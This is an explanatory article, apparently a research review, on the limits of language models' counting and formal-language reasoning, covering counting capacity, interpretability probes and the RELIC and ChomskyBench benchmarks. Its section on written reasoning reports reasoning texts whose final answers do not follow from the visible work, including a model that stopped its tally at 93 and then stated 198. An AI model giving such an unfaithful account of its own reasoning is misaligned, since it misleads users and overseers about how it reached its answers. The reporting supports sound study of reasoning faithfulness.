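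The newest models in the study date from the summer of 2026. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5 had a counting capacity of 179 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a capacity of 94. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, reached 352. The study does not cover the stronger models released since then. Newer models do not always count further. With reasoning off, capacity fell over three successive Claude Opus releases, from 618 for 4.6 to 158 for 4.7 and 133 for 4.8.

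Accuracy falls sharply at the limit. The fitted cut would mark a boundary even in a slow decline, so Dai and Fan scanned the region around the limit five more times in ten models and pooled the results. Accuracy typically dropped from 80% to 20% over a stretch about one tenth as long as the capacity. The drop took 11 items in GPT-5.4, from 205 to 216, and 41 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the wrong answers don't look like the result of a slowly growing error, although exact scoring can make a gradual change look sudden. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 wrong answers. When asked for only the last digit of the count, it was right at 233 of 240 lengths up to 479, so it had apparently kept the units and lost a hundred. The same error appeared when it wrote the number in words, so writing out the digits did not cause the error, though the reasoning before the answer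 could have.

Small differences in capacity mean little. Repeated scans near the limit usually agreed within a few percent, but a single scan that started from short lengths could differ from other scans of the same model by 20 to 30%. A model's pattern of mistakes is still distinctive enough to identify it. Dai and Fan tested eight model names that a reseller offered as different versions of Claude, whose capacities should have ranged from 92 to 622. All eight had capacities between 460 and 480 and gave nearly identical answers, and the reseller confirmed that a single model served all eight names.

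### Symbols, delimiters and tokens

These models count some symbols better than others, whereas a model that counted abstract items would count any symbol equally well. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 `a`s separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tested sixteen models with eleven combinations of symbol and delimiter, and the table shows the capacities of five of those models.

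| Model | `a`, comma | `b`, comma | `aa`, comma | `a`, space | `a`, section sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 292 | 428 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 301 | 293 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 214 | 171 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 64 | 5 | 50 | 18 |

The models ranked in mostly the same order across combinations of symbols and delimiter. Differences between models accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity on a logarithmic scale, and differences between combinations for only 6%. But those shares depend on how much the models' capacities differ. Among six models with similar capacities, they were 39% and 30%. Counting capacity can therefore distinguish a weak counter from a strong one, but the measured value applies only to the symbols and delimiter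 tested.

Many researchers blame counting errors on tokenization, because a word split into several tokens may be harder to recognize as one item. In the sixteen-model comparison, however, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within each model. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, by Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), tested seven models on counting lists of 3 to 15 items. Random strings of letters and digits took about four times as many tokens as common words, yet every model counted them 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, so tokenization could still matter in other ways.

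### Written reasoning and programs

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, even though a model that reasons in writing can note a subtotal and continue from there. The reasoning versions typically wrote 224 times as many tokens. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. DeepSeek V3.2's capacity went from 12 to at least 70.

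In sixteen of the 77 models, the reasoning version ran out of tokens before it reached a clear limit. Allowing these sixteen four times as many tokens raised the median change across all 77 from zero to one item.

Dai and Fan attribute the lack of a typical gain to the items being identical. A model can write "93 so far", but nothing in the text marks which `a` was the ninety-third. When every step has its own wording, the same models can continue much longer. GPT-5.6 Terra, which has a counting capacity of 115, simulated a four-state automaton on up to 320 input words and named the correct final state 97% of the time. On parity, a model has fewer states to track but might lose its place in a long run of identical 1s. For a prompted model, keeping its place in the string may be harder than tracking the state.

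The written reasoning also often doesn't explain the answer. The researchers read 697 reasoning texts that ended in a wrong count, and in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the visible work. The same can happen with correct answers. One model was given 198 items, stopped its tally at 93, and wrote that it would "settle on 198 as my count". In other texts, the model counted its own copy of the sequence, which stopped at a round number or ran far past the true end.

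A program can count without error, but only if the model gives it the right string. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the sequence into a tool call, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied it exactly up to 420 items and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. Code would probably let Claude Sonnet 5 count about five times as far as it does alone. For longer sequences, the program would be counting a string that contains copying errors. A program that reads the original prompt directly avoids this problem.

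The copying test also suggests that Claude Sonnet 5's failure at 90 items is not caused by an inability to read them. But copying is an easier way to go through the sequence, because the model can look back at the original for every symbol it writes.

### Is a readable count a used count?

Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists and found clearly different patterns of mistakes, which suggests that the models don't all lose track of items in the same way. Qwen 2.5 32B often answered odd lengths with a nearby even number, and its accuracy was 40 points lower on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items than on lists of 10, 12 and 14. A benchmark with only even lengths would have missed most of this weakness. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always guessed too low when it was wrong, while OLMo 2 32B favored a few middle-sized numbers.

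The researchers then trained a linear probe to read the count from the model's internal state just before it answers. On lists the model had miscounted, the probe still gave the right number 85 to 96% of the time. A probe trained on shuffled labels was right about 7% of the time. The model's internal state therefore seems to contain the correct count even when the model writes the wrong one.

A probe that seems to measure a count might simply be measuring the length of the text, because the number of items in a list of common words is closely related to the number of tokens. Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the target symbol with others. In six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, they could read the count and the total length independently, along nearly perpendicular directions of the internal state.

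Garcia places the failure at the output layer, which computes each token's score by multiplying that token's row of weights by the final internal state. A probe read the count almost perfectly, but the direction it used was nearly perpendicular to the rows for the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a form that the output layer doesn't use.

The small cosines are weak evidence for this conclusion. The internal state of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so almost any pair is nearly perpendicular. When Garcia fine-tuned the attention weights, the model learned to count, but the average cosine at an early layer stayed tiny (0.0089 before, 0.0070 after). The fine-tuning must have worked by changing later processing.

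The attempts at repair are more informative. The table gives accuracy in percent for counts from one to nine.

| Change to the model | Choice among nine digits | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Output rows for the digits retrained | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| Attention weights fine-tuned | 96.0 | 83.1 |

Uniform guessing among nine digits would score 11.1%. Retraining the digit rows shows that the final state contains usable information about the count, but the retraining didn't help when the model answered freely. This is puzzling because the same retrained model scored 60.3% when it chose one next token from its whole vocabulary, and a free answer begins with that choice. The cause may be how the program extracted a number from the longer answer.

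To test whether models use the readable count, Dai and Fan shifted it at the last token of the prompt, and the answers of all six models barely changed. When they shifted it at every item in the middle layers, the answers of three models moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of shift, while those of the other three didn't change.

A larger replacement worked better. The researchers copied the internal states of the last 8 to 12 items from one sequence into another and let the model continue. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. The count these models use therefore appears to lie in the states of many items, and the count a probe finds at the last token may be a by-product.

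Large language models probably miscount in two ways. When they get a short list wrong, the correct count is usually still present inside the model, but the model writes something else. Once lists exceeded a model's counting capacity, Dai and Fan could no longer read the exact count anywhere in the model. The value they could read from the early layers still rose with the number of items, but too slowly, and in the last layer it fell.

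Models that make the same mistake may also need different fixes. Like Qwen, Gemma 2 27B has trouble with odd lengths. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of one late layer, which corrected 20 to 25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. Even in Qwen, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 right answers wrong.

### Near-perfect counts up to 20

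In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report that some small models count short lists almost perfectly. They showed the models three worked examples and then asked for the length of a new list of up to 20 items. Qwen3.5 models with two, four and nine billion weights had accuracies of 78%, 96% and 100%.

This agrees with the capacity of 35 that Dai and Fan measured for the same nine-billion-weight model, since a test that ends at 20 cannot detect a limit at 35. The lower scores in the seven-model study are harder to explain. Gemma 2 27B had a counting capacity of 21 on identical letters but got only 38% of the lists of 3 to 15 common words right. Different words may be harder for it to count than a row of `a`s, but the prompts also differed. The Qwen3.5 models also had the advantages of a newer design and worked examples.

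A model that counts a list correctly may still fail to find an item by its position. On lists of 20 letters, the nine-billion-weight model found the item at a given position from the start 83.9% of the time, but from the end only 16.1% of the time. The second item from the end of such a list is the 19th from the start, so a model that can count the list and find the 19th item could combine the two, but this one evidently doesn't. Claude Opus 4.6, which can count over 600 `a`s, named the wrong letter in 27% of trials when Zhang and colleagues asked for the second-to-last of four.

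### Grammars in the prompt

Experimenters can get around the unknown training data by inventing a new language for every question. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, put a randomly generated context-free grammar into the prompt, followed by a string, and asked whether the grammar produces it. The rules look like this:

- S → NT5 NT2
- NT5 → NT0 NT5
- NT5 → `t23`
- NT0 → `t24`
- NT2 → `t4`

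To accept `t24 t23 t4`, a model has to determine that NT5 can produce the first two symbols and NT2 the third. The benchmark has 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The illegal strings are random sequences of the grammar's symbols. The researchers wrote a generator for near misses but saved it for stronger models.

Eight models took the test in April and May 2025. Their scores average the accuracy on legal and illegal strings, so chance is 50%.

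| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.4 |
| o4-mini | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 47.9 |

Accuracy fell fastest between about 5 and 15 symbols, and every model scored at or below chance on the largest grammars. The averaging matters because GPT-4.1 nano and mini labeled almost every 50-symbol string legal.

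A standard parsing algorithm needs time proportional to the size of the grammar and the cube of the string's length, so a string ten times as long takes about a thousand times as much work. The models' written reasoning instead peaked early, at about a tenth of the permitted length, and then shrank as the strings got longer. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the GPT-4.1 models usually tried to derive the string from the rules, and on longer ones they increasingly guessed from superficial features. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers could only infer the same change from the falling number of tokens.

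A low score on RELIC may therefore mean that a model stopped working through the problem before it reached the limit of its ability. The score also doesn't measure how the model would perform with a parsing program, which it might be able to write itself. The scores are more than a year and a half old, so they shouldn't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of language. Its benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks, many of which ask a model to simulate an abstract machine and report details such as the number of steps and the final state. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The twelve models tested date from the period of o3 and GPT-5. The last column of the table is a plain average of the published scores, in percent.

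| Language class | o3 | GPT-5 | Average of twelve models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| Context-free, deterministic | 20.7 | 6.9 | 13.0 |
| Context-free, nondeterministic | 28.6 | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Context-sensitive | 25.0 | 21.4 | 10.3 |
| Recursively enumerable (Turing machines) | 21.7 | 21.7 | 10.6 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that performance strictly follows the Chomsky hierarchy, with a steep drop between context-free and context-sensitive languages, but their scores support only a looser version of this claim. Regular tasks are the easiest on average, but both o3 and GPT-5 did worse on deterministic context-free tasks than on Turing-machine tasks. Each class has 15 to 29 tasks, so a single task changes a score by several points. The published percentages fit class sizes that add up to 125 tasks, not 115.

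Some failures may come from unclear questions. The paper's sample task describes a machine that recognizes palindromes of even length, and asks for the exact number of steps it takes on `abba`. The table of moves lists two moves for an `a` read in the same state. According to a comment in the checking program, context decides which one applies, but the question doesn't state that rule, so a model has to infer what the designer intended.

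The strict scoring also hides partial success. On average, o3 got 56.3% of answer parts right, but only 27.8% of whole answers. DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 12.5% to 39.1% when it had 32 attempts at each task and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. A majority vote among the same attempts reached only 17.4%. The paper estimates that passing 90% would take more than 10,000 attempts. Ordinary programs solve the same tasks in under a millisecond, so ChomskyBench, like RELIC, tests how well a model can carry out a procedure in text.

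### What the scores predict about other work

Petty and colleagues compared RELIC with tests of general knowledge, science questions and instruction following. They measured RELIC performance by the longest strings a model classifies reliably better than its own minimum accuracy, which is chance for most models. Models that did well by this measure also tended to do well on the other benchmarks. With only eight models, some much larger than others, almost any test of ability might show this pattern.

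Their measure also requires much less than counting capacity does, because a model qualifies at a given length even if it answers only slightly more than half of the yes-or-no questions correctly. The result also depends on the number of test strings. Four of the models were tested on up to 4,000 strings of each length, while o3 and the other three were tested on at most 800. A true accuracy of 52% would be about 2.5 standard errors above chance with 4,000 strings, but only 1.1 with 800, so the same ability could produce a shorter "longest length" for o3.

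Dai and Fan found that counting capacity correlated only weakly with performance on expert-level questions (0.24) and on repairing real software (0.31). It correlated more strongly with the task horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The task horizon estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a person would need. This correlation was still 0.74 across 24 models after they controlled for a general index of ability, and it remained significant after they corrected for having screened 66 benchmarks.

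It is less clear that counting capacity improves predictions. The general index alone predicted 81% of the variation in task horizon for unseen developers, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. But when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled sets of models, the estimated gain was 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −24 to 30.

Dai and Fan hypothesize that counting and long tasks both depend on keeping a running summary to which every earlier step contributes. They state that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Counting capacity fell from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 even as scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles on colored grids.

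In a related test without counting, a model must follow four objects through a series of swaps. With reasoning off, performance correlated with counting capacity at 0.66 across 22 models, and at 0.31 when the five Anthropic models were excluded. With reasoning on, a model can write down where each object is, so it doesn't need to hold the positions internally. The models could then typically follow 4.6 times as many swaps, but their counting capacity hardly changed.

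The researchers also tested whether counting shares a capacity with other tasks by having two models count while doing a second task. In single scans, applying a rule to a row of digits seemed to reduce counting capacity by 36% in one model and 28% in the other, but in five repeated scans neither model did worse than with easy control tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 did count about a third less far in all five scans when it also had to follow a chain of pointers. The two tasks may draw on the same capacity, or they may simply interfere with each other.

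Training experiments give more direct evidence of transfer than correlations do. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3.5 model with four billion weights to find items by position. Its accuracy on separate questions about indexing Python lists rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. The two tasks are closely related, so the gain is weak evidence of better programming in general. When Petty and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on RELIC questions and their yes-or-no answers, accuracy did not improve significantly even on new RELIC questions. Neither experiment measured performance on natural language. Dai and Fan did not train a model to count further and then check whether it could complete longer tasks, which would test their hypothesis more directly.
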